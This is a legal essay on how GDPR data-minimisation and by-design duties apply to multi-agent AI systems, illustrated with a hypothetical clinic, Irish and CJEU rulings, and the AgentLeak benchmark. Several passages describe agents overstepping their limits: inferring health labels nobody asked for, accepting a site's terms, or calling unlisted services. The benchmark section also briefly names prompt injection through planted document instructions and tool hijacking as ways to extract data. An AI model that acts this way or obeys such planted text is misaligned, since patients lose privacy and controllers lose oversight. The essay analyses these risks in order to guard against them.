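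TikTok challenged the decision in court, according to Arthur Cox's *Processing children’s personal data correctly*. The DPC's register still listed the fine as under appeal in September 2026, according to an online tracker's entry, *TikTok fined €345M over children's default settings*. Such a fine is not payable until a court confirms it.

A fourth case concerned a permission that software issued automatically. Facebook used coded identifiers called tokens to control access to parts of its platform. When someone used a video uploader together with two other features, the uploader generated a token that gave access to another user's entire profile. In September 2018, attackers used this flaw to reach about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*, in December 2024 the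 regulator fined Meta €130 million for failing to ensure data protection by design and €110 million for failing to ensure it by default.

### From public exposure to internal access

In all four cases, outsiders could see or take the data. Some of the DPC's reasoning depends on this and some does not.

In the Instagram decision, the Data Protection Commission gave three reasons why public accounts were not a necessary or proportionate default: children may be less able than adults to change a setting, publication was global, and children who did not want a public account did not need it. The second reason does not apply inside a clinic, where there is no global audience. The other two apply fairly well, because patients cannot change the clinic's settings at all and a reminder can be written without a diagnosis. Meta also applied the same rule to children and businesses, although it could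 tell them apart. The clinic's software can likewise distinguish an agent that writes reminders from one that checks insurance.

The DPC did not have to decide whether those reasons would have been enough without the global audience. It relied heavily on the danger that predatory adults would contact children, which arose only because strangers could see the accounts.

The token case comes closest to an agent with excessive permissions. The Data Protection Commission found that the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" for the processing in which Meta used them. The Commission was comparing a permission with a task, and the same comparison could be made for a reminder writer that holds a key to the whole shared memory. It dealt with security against attack in a separate finding on Article 25(1). Still, the breach prompted the inquiry, and the Commission found that both failures contributed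 to a risk of fraud and identity theft. The case supports the argument that an excessive permission can infringe Article 25(2), but it does not show that a regulator would act on one that nobody had exploited. Decisions about excessive access by insiders are more directly relevant to that question.

### A whole mailbox with one click

Suppose the clinic adds an assistant to its patient app, and the assistant can search the patient's email for a referral letter. When the patient presses "Connect", the assistant gains access to twelve years of messages. The clinic could argue that this access is not a default, because the assistant could not read any messages until the patient acted.

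Meta similarly argued that users who switched to Instagram business accounts and displayed their contact details did so "at their own election, in a fully informed manner". The Data Protection Commission rejected this argument because the switching process did not adequately prevent inadvertent or inappropriate publication. For much of the period, children also could not have a business account without publishing their contact details. The "Connect" button limits the patient's choice in the same way, because the clinic decided that asking the assistant to find a letter would open the entire mailbox.

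The way an interface presents a choice also matters. The Irish Times' *TikTok motivates millions of children to skip privacy setting, Irish regulator finds* (2023) describes how TikTok's wording encouraged children to "skip" the private option and seemed to trivialise the decision. At the EDPB's direction, the DPC added a finding that TikTok had infringed the principle of fairness. The EDPB's summary tells businesses not to pressure or confuse users into sharing more than they intend. It also tells businesses that ask for consent to make declining or adjusting the settings as easy as accepting.

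These precedents concern children and publication to the world, so a regulator might give more weight to an adult's click. There are also good reasons to let adults grant broad access. Someone who wants an assistant to manage all her correspondence needs to connect the whole mailbox, and if the system asked permission for each message, she would soon approve every request without reading it.

The most defensible reading of Article 25(2) is that a user's click counts as choosing wider processing only to the extent that the user could see and refuse it. If a clinic's app first offers to search a patient's mailbox once for a referral letter, and she instead gives it permanent access to all her mail, she has chosen the wider processing. If full access was the only option, the clinic set it by default. Even an informed choice covers only her own data, not that of other people whose messages are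 in the mailbox, such as a sister who wrote about her pregnancy or a colleague who wrote about his divorce.

Sometimes the mail provider offers other companies only one permission, which covers the entire mailbox, but the clinic can still limit how the assistant uses it. The clinic's software can search for the referring doctor's name, pass only the matching letter to the model and then disconnect.

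## Deciding which personal data a component needs

The controller has to decide which data fields each component needs before anyone can tell whether a component received too much. The fields it chooses are the component's *allowed set*. Some choices are easy, such as passing a model one referral letter instead of twelve years of mail. Most are harder, because every component needs some data and could plausibly use more.

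### The necessity test

The GDPR does not list the fields a scheduler or an insurance checker may see. Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. According to recital 39, controllers should process personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". A controller can apply this test in three steps:

1. State the purpose narrowly enough that some data could turn out to be unnecessary for it.
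2. For each piece of data, ask whether the purpose could reasonably be achieved without it, or with a less revealing version of it.
3. Leave out whatever fails, before it reaches the component.

Suppose the scheduler's purpose is to find a slot soon enough for the patient's condition. Her diagnosis is relevant because some conditions can't wait. But if a nurse has already rated the case as urgent or routine, the rating is enough to choose a slot and reveals much less about her. The scheduler should get the rating instead of the diagnosis.

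Article 5(1)(c) also requires personal data to be adequate, so the set of data a component is allowed to use can be too small. For example, an insurance checker cannot work without a policy number.

The CJEU applied the test to a single form field in January 2025, in case C-394/23, *Mousse*. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made every customer tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French supervisory authority, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint. The CNIL considered the title necessary for the transport contract, and considered asking for it consistent with data minimisation because businesses commonly address people by title. Mousse challenged the decision before France's Council of State, which referred the case to the CJEU.

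SNCF Connect and the French government argued that lawmakers did not intend the GDPR to regulate forms of address. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024), written by an independent adviser to the Court, rejects this argument because the case concerned a company's automated processing of its customers' data. A clinic's argument that messages between its agents are a mere technical detail could fail for a similar reason.

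The Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), explains that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to performing the contract properly. The railway has to communicate with its customers, for example to send tickets and announce changes, but it can do so with a gender-neutral greeting, which the Court considered a workable and less intrusive solution.

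SNCF Connect could also try to rely on a different legal ground, its legitimate interest in marketing. The CJEU asked whether, under that ground, the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. Using only customers' first names and surnames appeared to be enough for that aim.

The Court also held that neither common practice nor a person's right to object later makes data necessary. A clinic therefore could not justify forwarding the whole conversation by showing that most agent frameworks do so. The right to object would not help either, because it arises only if the processing is already necessary. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025) concludes that controllers must look for alternatives that use less data at the design stage, even if these work in a fundamentally different way.

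*Mousse* concerned the collection of one field, while *Schrems v Meta* (Case C-446/21, decided in October 2024) concerned what a company may do with the data it has gathered. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over personalised advertising on Facebook. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024), Meta used plug-ins embedded in other companies' websites, including sites aimed at gay users.

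*Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) covers personal data whether Meta obtained it from the user or from third parties. Data minimisation prevents a company from combining and analysing all of this data to target advertisements with no time limit and "without distinction as to type of data". A company therefore has to determine which data a particular use requires, even if it already holds the data.

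The clinic's coordinator makes no distinction between types of data when it forwards every field to every worker, and a log that nobody clears keeps data with no restriction as to time. The comparison with Meta is limited, because Meta was building advertising profiles from people's behaviour across the web and the Court ruled out only unlimited use. The judgment does not settle whether a clinic may send a worker four fields or ten.

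### Whole task or single operation

Personal data can be necessary for a task as a whole but not for every operation within it. The AEPD applies data minimisation at both levels, using the example of a system that replies to emails automatically. The system needs the recipient's name to send the reply, but the step that checks the draft's syntax does not. The sending step needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the content of the message.

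For a program that sends email, what it does with the data matters as well as which data it receives. The program has to handle the message text, and under the AEPD's approach it may transmit that text, but it does not need to classify the message by topic.

A controller might prefer to ask only whether the overall purpose requires a field, and the GDPR offers some support for this. Article 5(1)(c) mentions purposes, not operations, and under Article 4(2) a whole "set of operations" can count as processing. On that reading, the email system needs both the name and the text, so every component may have both. A controller is free to argue for this reading because the AEPD's guidance does not bind courts or other supervisory authorities.

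Whether a data field is necessary depends on the operation, but this reading treats necessity as a property of the field. The clinic can book the appointment and remind the patient without sending a diagnosis to the reminder writer, so sending it fails the necessity test even if "booking appointments" is the only purpose the clinic has named. The AEPD's approach applies to agents without a special rule, though whether failing the test is by itself an infringement is a separate question.

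*Mousse* offers more limited support for the AEPD. According to Taylor Wessing, when a contract covers several separable services, the controller must show necessity for each one. Checking insurance cover and sending reminders could well be separable, since a clinic can offer one without the other. The judgment does not extend this requirement to individual steps like a syntax check.

An assessment by operation also needs a stopping point, because a developer can always divide an operation into smaller ones. The component is the most practical place to stop, because the controller can control what data each component receives. If the reminder writer's model composes the text and a separate messaging tool sends it, only the tool needs the phone number. If one program does both, assessing the two steps separately achieves little, because the program has the number either way.

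### The clinic's record, field by field

Suppose the patient's record has 12 fields: name, birth date, phone, email, address, insurer, policy number, diagnosis, medication, urgency, preferred times and payment status. The coordinator sends all 12 to each of its three workers.

| Worker | Fields it needs | Needed | Received but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Urgency, preferred times | 2 | 10 |
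| Insurance checker | Name, birth date, insurer, policy number | 4 | 8 |
| Reminder writer | Name, phone | 2 | 10 |
| All three | | 8 | 28 |

The workers need 8 of the coordinator's 36 field deliveries, so the other 28 (78%) are unnecessary. The count excludes the appointment type, which comes from the patient's request, and the time and place, which come from the scheduler.

If the clinic looked only at the overall purpose, it would catch fewer of these deliveries. It would drop the five of the 12 fields that no worker needs, but it could still send the other seven to every worker. That makes 21 deliveries, 13 more than the workers need. If the coordinator then used the diagnosis to choose a doctor, the diagnosis would also count as necessary for the booking as a whole, and the reminder writer could receive it again.

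The 78% depends on judgements that another reviewer might make differently. The insurance checker needs the name and birth date only if the insurer uses them to match the patient to her policy. If the policy number and the insurer's name are enough, the workers need 6 deliveries and the unnecessary share rises to 83%. The reminder writer could leave out the patient's name, but a name helps when a family shares one phone. Recording a reason beside each field would help the clinic demonstrate compliance and reveal any field included only because the framework sends it.

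The count also gives every field the same weight. Six of the 28 unnecessary deliveries contain the patient's diagnosis or medication, and exposing these can harm her far more than exposing her preferred times. A clinic that cannot fix everything at once should start with those six.

Whether the coordinator itself needs all 12 fields depends on the job the clinic has given it. It does not need the email address, postal address, medication or payment status, which leaves eight. Of these, it uses the name to write the confirmation and perhaps the diagnosis to choose a doctor. It reads the other six only to pass them on.

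The clinic could remove that need by changing the design. Ordinary code could look up each worker's fields using a patient number, so the coordinator would never see them:

| Design | Fields the coordinator receives | Fields the workers receive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward everything | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Coordinator selects fields for each worker | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Code looks up fields for each worker | 2 | 8 | 10 |

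After *Mousse*, a clinic cannot easily defend a need for personal data that exists only because of its own design when a workable alternative is available. The coordinator needs the insurer's answer to deal with problems, for example when the insurer refuses cover and the patient has to decide whether to pay, but it can do this without the policy number.

Besides the record, the coordinator receives the patient's message that her employer must not know about the visit. The clinic never asked for this information but is still responsible for it. DLA Piper's *EU CJEU Insight* (2024) reports that the CJEU similarly held the operator of a Bulgarian public register to be a controller, even though a document it had received contained personal data that the law did not require. The reminder writer should receive an instruction to keep the text message neutral, but not the reason for it.

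Disclosing one piece of personal data also does not make related data available for use. Schrems had spoken about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but Meta could not rely on that statement to process other data about his orientation for advertising. The ruling concerned an exception in Article 9 for information that people have made public themselves. The necessity test leads to a similar result in the clinic, where a patient's mention of her knee does not make the rest of her medical history necessary for booking the appointment.

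### Purposes as broad as "help the user"

The clinic can draw up these lists because booking an appointment is a narrow task. If a general assistant's stated purpose is to "help the user", almost any fact about a person could count as necessary.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. The ICO's views do not bind EU authorities, but UK law has kept the GDPR's wording on data minimisation.

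Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026) argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that purpose limitation becomes "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance. If they are right, even careful drafting cannot provide a fixed purpose against which to test necessity.

The legally relevant purpose is the controller's, whatever the agent's goal. The AEPD points out that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. "Help the user" is not specific enough either, because it describes a product. The purpose becomes specific when the user asks for something, such as moving a dentist's appointment to Friday. The provider cannot predict that request, but it can decide beforehand to withhold calendar access until a request involves the calendar. For this request, the assistant needs Friday's free times and the dentist's contact details, but not the user's bank statements.

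The argument in Fenwick et al. is stronger when the request is vague. A user who asks an assistant to "sort out my finances" has not said which accounts or bills it should examine. The assistant can ask, or list the accounts and let her choose. Either step makes the assistant slower and a little less impressive, but it produces a purpose that someone can test. If the purpose stays broad, the controller still has to set limits. In *Schrems*, the Court did not allow Meta to use all its data for personalised advertising, which is also a broad purpose.

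The ICO also wants a specified purpose for each stage of processing, including development. If the clinic keeps old bookings to improve its agents, it is therefore using them for a separate purpose, and made-up patient records may work just as well.

### Purposes that change during a task

An agent can also start with a clear purpose and then move away from it. Navaie's article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an assistant that manages a user's inbox and calendar. The user asks it to schedule a follow-up with Dr Rossi in the week of 14 October. The assistant reads recent messages, checks the calendar and looks up travel times. It sends Dr Rossi's last message to an outside summarising service to extract possible dates, and uses a service outside the European Economic Area to translate an Italian phrase.

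The assistant then finds an attached discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help sort later messages. This unrequested label is new personal data about the user's health, so Article 9 may prohibit creating it unless an exception applies. The assistant also finds a conflict with a "Union organizing meeting" and calls a scheduling plug-in to negotiate a new time with the attendees.

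The necessity test can miss this kind of drift if the controller lets the purpose change to match what the agent does. The user asked only for one appointment to be arranged, and the label is not necessary for that, though it may well be necessary for sorting medical mail. The controller therefore has to test each operation against the original purpose, unless it has properly adopted a new one.

Navaie proposes "purpose locks and goal-change gates" to enforce this. The platform keeps the agent's goal in a form that software can inspect. When the agent proposes to expand the goal, the platform checks whether the new purpose has a legal ground and is compatible with the old one. It can then block the change, ask the user for consent or refer the decision to a person.

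A gate works only if the platform detects that the goal has changed. In this example, the assistant might treat the label as part of scheduling and never propose a new goal. A fixed list of permitted operations is easier to enforce, because a scheduling agent without permission to create labels can't create one, however it describes the task. But the list may also block a helpful step that nobody foresaw.

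The AEPD warns that an agent's uncontrolled reasoning can breach data minimisation by inferring new categories of data, even when the agent has collected nothing new. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether their agents could infer special-category data while pursuing an apparently unrelated purpose. If so, they need a valid legal ground and an Article 9 condition, and must make people aware of the possibility. Alternatively, they can consider technical measures to restrict such inferences. Here, they could remove the discharge note from the scheduling agent's context, since the agent doesn't need it to find a date.

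### Data that might improve the answer

Developers often want to share more data because language models tend to give better answers when they have relevant context. Some of the people the ICO consulted argued for broad access at the start, saying it helps an agent learn and personalise its results. Others favoured narrow access that users could widen as they came to trust the system.

The ICO says that organisations need a justifiable reason to give an agent access to information, and should not do so "just because it might be useful in the future". The AEPD similarly says that agents should not rely on "brute force" with data volume to be effective. These warnings address speculative benefits and are less helpful for data that measurably improve the result. *Mousse* leaves some room to argue for using such data, because under the legitimate-interests ground a less intrusive method counts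 against the processing only if it works just as effectively.

The clinic can test the claim before relying on it. Suppose the scheduler books 200 appointments for invented patients without seeing their diagnoses, and chooses a suitable length for 180 of them. With the diagnosis in its context, it chooses a suitable length for 190. The diagnosis has improved the results, which would give a controller some evidence to justify sharing it.

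The comparison is incomplete, though, until the clinic has also tried a less revealing alternative. A nurse could add a field that records only whether the patient needs extra time. If the scheduler also gets 190 right using this field instead of the diagnosis, it doesn't need the diagnosis. The new field still reveals something about the patient, but it doesn't disclose her illness to the scheduler or to anyone who reads its logs.

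A result in between, such as 186, is harder to judge. The clinic could argue that booking without the diagnosis is not equally effective. A patient could answer that the clinic can still book appointments that way and correct the few mistakes by phone, so her diagnosis is not indispensable. The patient has the better argument if the clinic relies on its contract with her, because the CJEU interpreted that ground strictly. But the CJEU has set no numerical threshold, and the consequences of a mistake also matter, since a missed warning about blood thinners before an injection could injure someone, while an appointment that is ten minutes too short is a nuisance.

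### Needs that emerge at run time

Sometimes nobody can know which fields a component needs until it starts work. The insurer might tell the insurance checker that a patient's policy number has expired and ask for her address to find the new one. To avoid such failures, a developer could give the checker every patient's address from the start.

The checker doesn't need the patient's address for every booking. If the clinic makes 200 bookings a day and the insurer asks for an address in four of them, sending the address every time means sending it unnecessarily 196 times. The checker can start with its four fields and fetch the address when the insurer asks for it. The coordinator can work the same way. It can usually choose a doctor from the patient's own message, and needs the diagnosis only when she writes something like "my usual check-up".

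The ICO suggests that agents could ask a human for permission when they need access to personal information. This suits unusual requests. For routine ones, the clinic could write a rule that releases the address whenever the insurer reports an expired policy, and ask a member of staff only when no rule applies.

Such a rule should depend on evidence other than the agent's own explanation. A language model can produce a plausible reason for requesting almost any field, so requiring one provides little protection. The insurer's reply is better evidence because software can check that it arrived.

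Fetching data later does not postpone the controller's duty. The clinic may not know which patients' addresses it will need, but it can decide before launch who or what may release them. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator tries to influence the design of AI products before any processing starts. This work is voluntary for the companies and separate from formal inquiries. The regulator's observations from 2021 to 2025 cover data minimisation, transparency, legal grounds and the right to object.

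The clinic can then correct the lists based on experience. If the insurance checker fetches the address in nine bookings out of ten, the clinic should find out why, and may have to add the address to the allowed set. If the coordinator goes three months without needing a diagnosis, the clinic can withdraw the coordinator's permission to fetch them.

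## Who is responsible for each component of an agent system

The clinic can write an allowed set for every component, but other companies wrote most of the clinic's software and may run part of it. Article 25 still places its obligations only on the controller. The EDPB adds that the controller is responsible for data protection by design and by default even in work done for it by its processors and their subcontractors.

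### Processors and software producers

Article 28 allows the clinic to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that they will comply with the GDPR. A contract must bind each processor to follow the clinic's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. A processor may bring in a subcontractor only with the clinic's authorisation, and must impose the same duties on it. The compulsory contract terms do not mention data minimisation, so the clinic has to add terms for that itself. For example, it could require the company that hosts its language model to delete every prompt after answering it.

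People who only write software have no duties under Article 25. Under Recital 78, producers "should be encouraged to take into account the right to data protection" when they develop products, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself. The recital also states that public tenders should consider data protection by design and by default, which gives a public hospital a reason to demand both from bidders. A private clinic can make the same demands, though a large vendor may ignore them.

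Suppose the clinic downloaded its framework and runs it on its own servers, and one line of the framework's code attaches the whole conversation to every hand-over. The framework's developers never receive patient data, so they are neither controllers nor processors, and a supervisory authority cannot hold them to Article 25. The clinic alone is responsible for the copying, even if nobody there has read that line.

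If the clinic rents the same framework as an online service, the vendor handles patients' data on the clinic's behalf. *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR*, a summary of the AEPD's guide by the law firm Freshfields, says the provider of a complete agent system will typically be a processor. The clinic can instruct the vendor to stop the copying, but the clinic remains responsible if the service offers no way to stop it.

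A vendor can also be a processor and a controller at once. If it uses the clinic's conversations to retrain its own models, it has chosen that purpose itself and is the controller for it. The AEPD accepts that such further use can be lawful, but expects the clinic to check the contract and terms of service for it. Depending on how seriously the processing could affect people, the clinic may also need other evidence, such as its own tests or incidents reported by other customers.

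### Whether a software agent can be a recipient

Some of the clinic's duties depend on who receives the data. A *recipient* is a person, company, public authority or other body to which someone discloses personal data. A *third party* is anyone other than the data subject, the controller, the processor and the people who process data under the direct authority of either. The company that hosts the clinic's model is a recipient but not a third party, while the insurer is both. The clinic must tell patients who the recipients are, or at least which categories they belong to.

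The clinic's receptionist is neither a recipient nor a third party. In June 2023, the CJEU confirmed in case C-579/21 that such an employee is not a recipient. J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. The bank had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest, because someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to a customer he advised. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, J.M. asked who had looked at his data, when and why. The bank gave its reasons but withheld the names.

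In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU held that employees are not recipients when they process data under the controller's authority and in accordance with its instructions. J.M., whose data had been consulted, was therefore entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, as the CJEU's press release explains, but could not demand the employees' names as recipients. The Court allowed for disclosing names when a person needs them to exercise his rights effectively, provided the controller takes the employees' own rights into account.

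A software agent cannot be a recipient either, for the same reason that it cannot be a controller or a processor. Even if an agent that chooses its own steps resembles an employee in some ways, an employee who follows instructions is not a recipient. When the coordinator sends a record to a reminder writer that runs entirely on the clinic's own servers, the clinic discloses nothing to a recipient and need not list the reminder writer in its privacy notice.

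The comparison between an agent and an employee fails when the agent departs from its instructions. A receptionist who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis out of curiosity is no longer acting on the clinic's instructions, so the Court's reasoning does not cover her. An agent that fetches a diagnosis against its instructions is not a person and cannot bear responsibility itself, so the clinic is most plausibly still the one processing the data.

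Patients can also use *Pankki S* to find out about internal sharing. The judges observed that log data show how often and how intensively someone consulted a person's data, which helps that person check whether the stated purpose explains the consultations. If each prompt counts as a consultation, a patient who requests access could learn that the clinic's software consulted her record eight times to book one appointment. The bank's reason for withholding names would not apply to the agents, because software has no privacy to protect. But the AEPD points out that an agent system's logs also contain data about the staff who use it.

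### Four kinds of hop

A hop is the passage of data from one component to another. The clinic's further duties depend on who runs the receiving component and where:

| Hop | Contract | Legal basis | Notice to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between components the clinic runs | None | The existing one, if the purpose stays the same | No new recipient |
| To a processor, such as a model's host | Article 28 contract | The clinic's existing one | The processor or its category |
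| To another controller, such as the insurer | An arrangement if the two are joint controllers | One for the clinic to disclose the data and one for the recipient to use them | The recipient or its category, and usually a notice from the recipient |
| To a processor or controller outside the EU | As for that processor or controller, often with standard clauses added | As above, and the transfer rules must also allow it | As above, plus the transfer and its safeguards |

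Articles 5 and 25 apply to the clinic in all four cases.

When the clinic's agent runs entirely locally, the AEPD sees no need for further analysis of who is responsible. The clinic doesn't need a new legal basis if the agent does what a clerk used to do with the same data, but it does need one for additional processing, such as keeping old bookings to train the scheduler. It must also inform patients before using their data for a new purpose.

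A message between two agents on the same server can still legally count as sending personal data to an outside processor. In the clinic's program, the coordinator and the scheduler run on one server, but the clinic rents the language models behind them. If company A hosts the coordinator's model and company B hosts the workers' models, including the scheduler's, then putting the coordinator's delegation message into the scheduler's prompt sends the patient's record to company B. Of the eight prompts for the knee appointment, two go to A and six go to B.

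Both companies are recipients, and the clinic needs a contract with each. A staff member can therefore add a recipient by selecting a different model in a settings menu, without changing the agents' code. A call over the internet to a server that the clinic owns and runs at another branch is legally internal, so it adds no recipient.

The clinic's privacy notice may describe companies A and B by category, but an access request can require more detail. In *Pankki S*, the judges cited an earlier ruling that people have a right to information about the specific recipients of their data. The clinic therefore needs a record of which company received which prompts.

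An agent can pass data from one controller to another. In the AEPD's example, a health facility's agent automatically sends an insurer data about treatment costs under an insurance contract. The clinic's insurance checker makes a similar call. The clinic needs a legal basis for the disclosure, and an exception under Article 9 if the data reveal something about the patient's health. The insurer then makes its own decisions about the data within the law. The clinic cannot instruct it to delete a diagnosis, as it could a processor, so the clinic has to keep unnecessary data out of the call.

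The same applies if the clinic offers appointments through a booking site whose own agent negotiates times with the scheduler. The agents exchange free text, and the scheduler might mention a diagnosis to explain why a patient needs an early slot. To a developer, this message may look just like one between the clinic's own agents, but legally the clinic has disclosed health data to another controller, possibly without a legal basis. If the clinic and the site jointly decide why and how to process the booking data, they may be joint controllers, like Russmedia and its advertiser, and would then have to agree on who handles which duties.

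An agent can also create a relationship with a new outside party in the middle of a task. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf to get access to a service. If the scheduler accepts a website's terms to see the site's calendar, it may send data to a company that nobody at the clinic has assessed. The AEPD requires controllers to document their data flows and identify the role of each outside party. This documentation can stay accurate only if the agents cannot call services it doesn't list.

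When the clinic transfers data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the transfer rules apply in addition to the duties for a processor or another controller. The clinic may transfer the data if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses are in place. There are also narrow exceptions, for example for explicit consent.

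The AEPD wants the controller to inform people about such transfers and record the destination country. If the safeguards are missing, the controller has to consider redesigning the agents or choosing another system. It has to do this in advance, because an agent can pick a foreign translation service in seconds, which leaves no time to negotiate clauses. The clinic also needs to know the whole chain of subcontractors, since a model host in Dublin may pass prompts to a company outside the area.

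### Messages that carry tokens instead of names

The clinic could replace each patient's name with a token, such as a random number, before a message leaves its servers. If the message then contained no personal data for the company receiving it, some of the duties might no longer apply. The CJEU ruled on a similar situation on 4 September 2025, in case C-413/23 P.

After Banco Popular Español failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*, Deloitte never received the database that linked the codes to people.

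Several of the people affected complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU overturned that judgment and sent the case back to the General Court. The dispute arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

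The Court reached three conclusions:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. They may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying the people concerned.
- Whether the controller must tell people about a recipient depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data. The SRB therefore had this duty whatever Deloitte could find out.

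Tokens do not change the legal status of data in messages between components that the clinic runs itself, because the clinic keeps the list that links the tokens to patients.

For a company that hosts a model, the status depends on what else the company receives. If it hosts the models for both the coordinator and the workers, and the coordinator's prompt contains the patient's name next to her number, it has received the link between the two and is in a different position from Deloitte. The clinic could avoid this by having its own code insert the tokens before the first prompt. The rest of the text can still identify the patient, for example if the doctor's notes call her the mayor of a named village.

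The clinic must still tell patients about the host. The Court did not decide whether a controller also needs an Article 28 contract or transfer safeguards when the recipient cannot identify anyone. A host could argue that it processes no personal data and so cannot be a processor. But both duties also fall on the clinic, and for the clinic the data are still personal. The clinic also has a practical reason to keep both, because a single name left in a prompt would make them necessary.

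### The pending amendments to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 contained separate proposals to amend the AI Act and the GDPR, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act proposal in May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The AI Act amendment has been in force since July 2026 and does not alter Article 25 of the GDPR.

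The GDPR amendments are not yet law, so the existing GDPR still applies. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and negotiations on the final law will follow.

The member states rejected a narrower definition of personal data, which would have stated that someone else's ability to identify a person is not enough to make information personal data for an organisation. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they added wording on pseudonymisation instead. The EDPB and the EDPS had also objected, and IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that the definition "should say what personal data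 is, instead of what it is not".

Keeping the old definition of personal data would not undo *EDPS v SRB*, which interprets that definition. A host that receives only tokens could still argue that it holds no personal data, but it would have to show this from the circumstances of each case.

The member states also want to state expressly that legitimate interests can justify processing personal data to develop and operate AI systems. According to Cornelißen, this would settle a disputed point, since many providers already rely on that ground for training. It would help the clinic little with over-sharing, because processing based on legitimate interests must still be necessary, and health data also need an exception under Article 9.

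The Commission proposed no change to Article 25. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the GDPR amendments as limited and lists changes to purpose limitation, breach notification and automated decisions, among others. White's account of the member states' position does not mention Article 25 either. The Commission's closest proposal to a duty for producers would require web browsers to transmit users' privacy choices automatically, but Cornelißen reports that the member states' text contains no such requirement.

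Germany's data protection authorities want the reform to go further. The DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a joint resolution of the federal and state authorities, calls for making manufacturers and providers of standard software responsible under the GDPR. In its press release, the DSK argues that responsibility should lie with those who decide how a product is designed. The Bundesrat's *Drucksache 34/26* (2026), a decision of the chamber that represents Germany's states, asks the Commission for a proposal modelled on the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which both place duties on product makers.

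Such a duty would help with the framework that attaches the whole conversation to every hand-over. Its developers could correct the default once for all its users, whereas today each clinic has to discover the problem itself. They could also supply a filter that passes on nothing until someone lists the permitted fields, but the clinic would still have to write the list.

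## Measurements of how much agents over-share internally

An allowed set also lets researchers measure over-sharing by comparing the fields a component received with the fields it needed. El Yagoubi and colleagues did this on a large scale with AgentLeak, the benchmark cited earlier for its review of agent frameworks. They describe a healthcare workflow that over-shared much as the clinic's did.

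### How AgentLeak works

AgentLeak contains 1,000 tasks, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task comes with a store of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers or salaries. The median task has 29 such fields, only three of which are in the allowed set.

Two experts in each domain, such as healthcare compliance officers or financial auditors, rated how necessary each field was on a four-point scale. A field entered the allowed set only if both experts rated it at least "probably required". Their ratings agreed well in all four domains.

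Half of the tasks involve no attack. In the others, an attacker tries to extract data, for example by planting instructions in a document that an agent will read or by taking control of a tool.

The researchers ran the tasks on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and one worker. This gave them 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They then looked for fields outside the allowed set in the final outputs, the messages between agents and the shared memory. The search had three stages:

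1. Software looks for unique marker strings that the researchers planted in the data.
2. It looks for recognisable formats, such as card numbers and diagnosis codes.
3. A small language model judges whether the text conveys a protected field in other words, for example "is being treated for diabetes" in place of a code.

In a test on 1,000 separate pieces of text, the language-model judge missed 7.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean pieces. An expert reviewed 100 of the leaks found in the full search and confirmed 94.

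### Results for models from 2024

All five models came out in 2024, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. With two agents, 68.8% of runs over-shared in messages, 46.7% in shared memory and 27.2% in the final output. The models differed widely:

| Model | Over-shared in messages | Over-shared in final output | Clean output, but over-shared internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% | 24.8% |
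| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% | 59.6% |
| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| All five | 68.8% | 27.2% | 41.7% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced over-sharing in the final output, which occurred in 43.2% of runs with a single agent. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's more structured prompt may have made the answers less wordy, but they did not test this. Most of the two-agent system's over-sharing took place in messages between the agents, which a single agent does not need.

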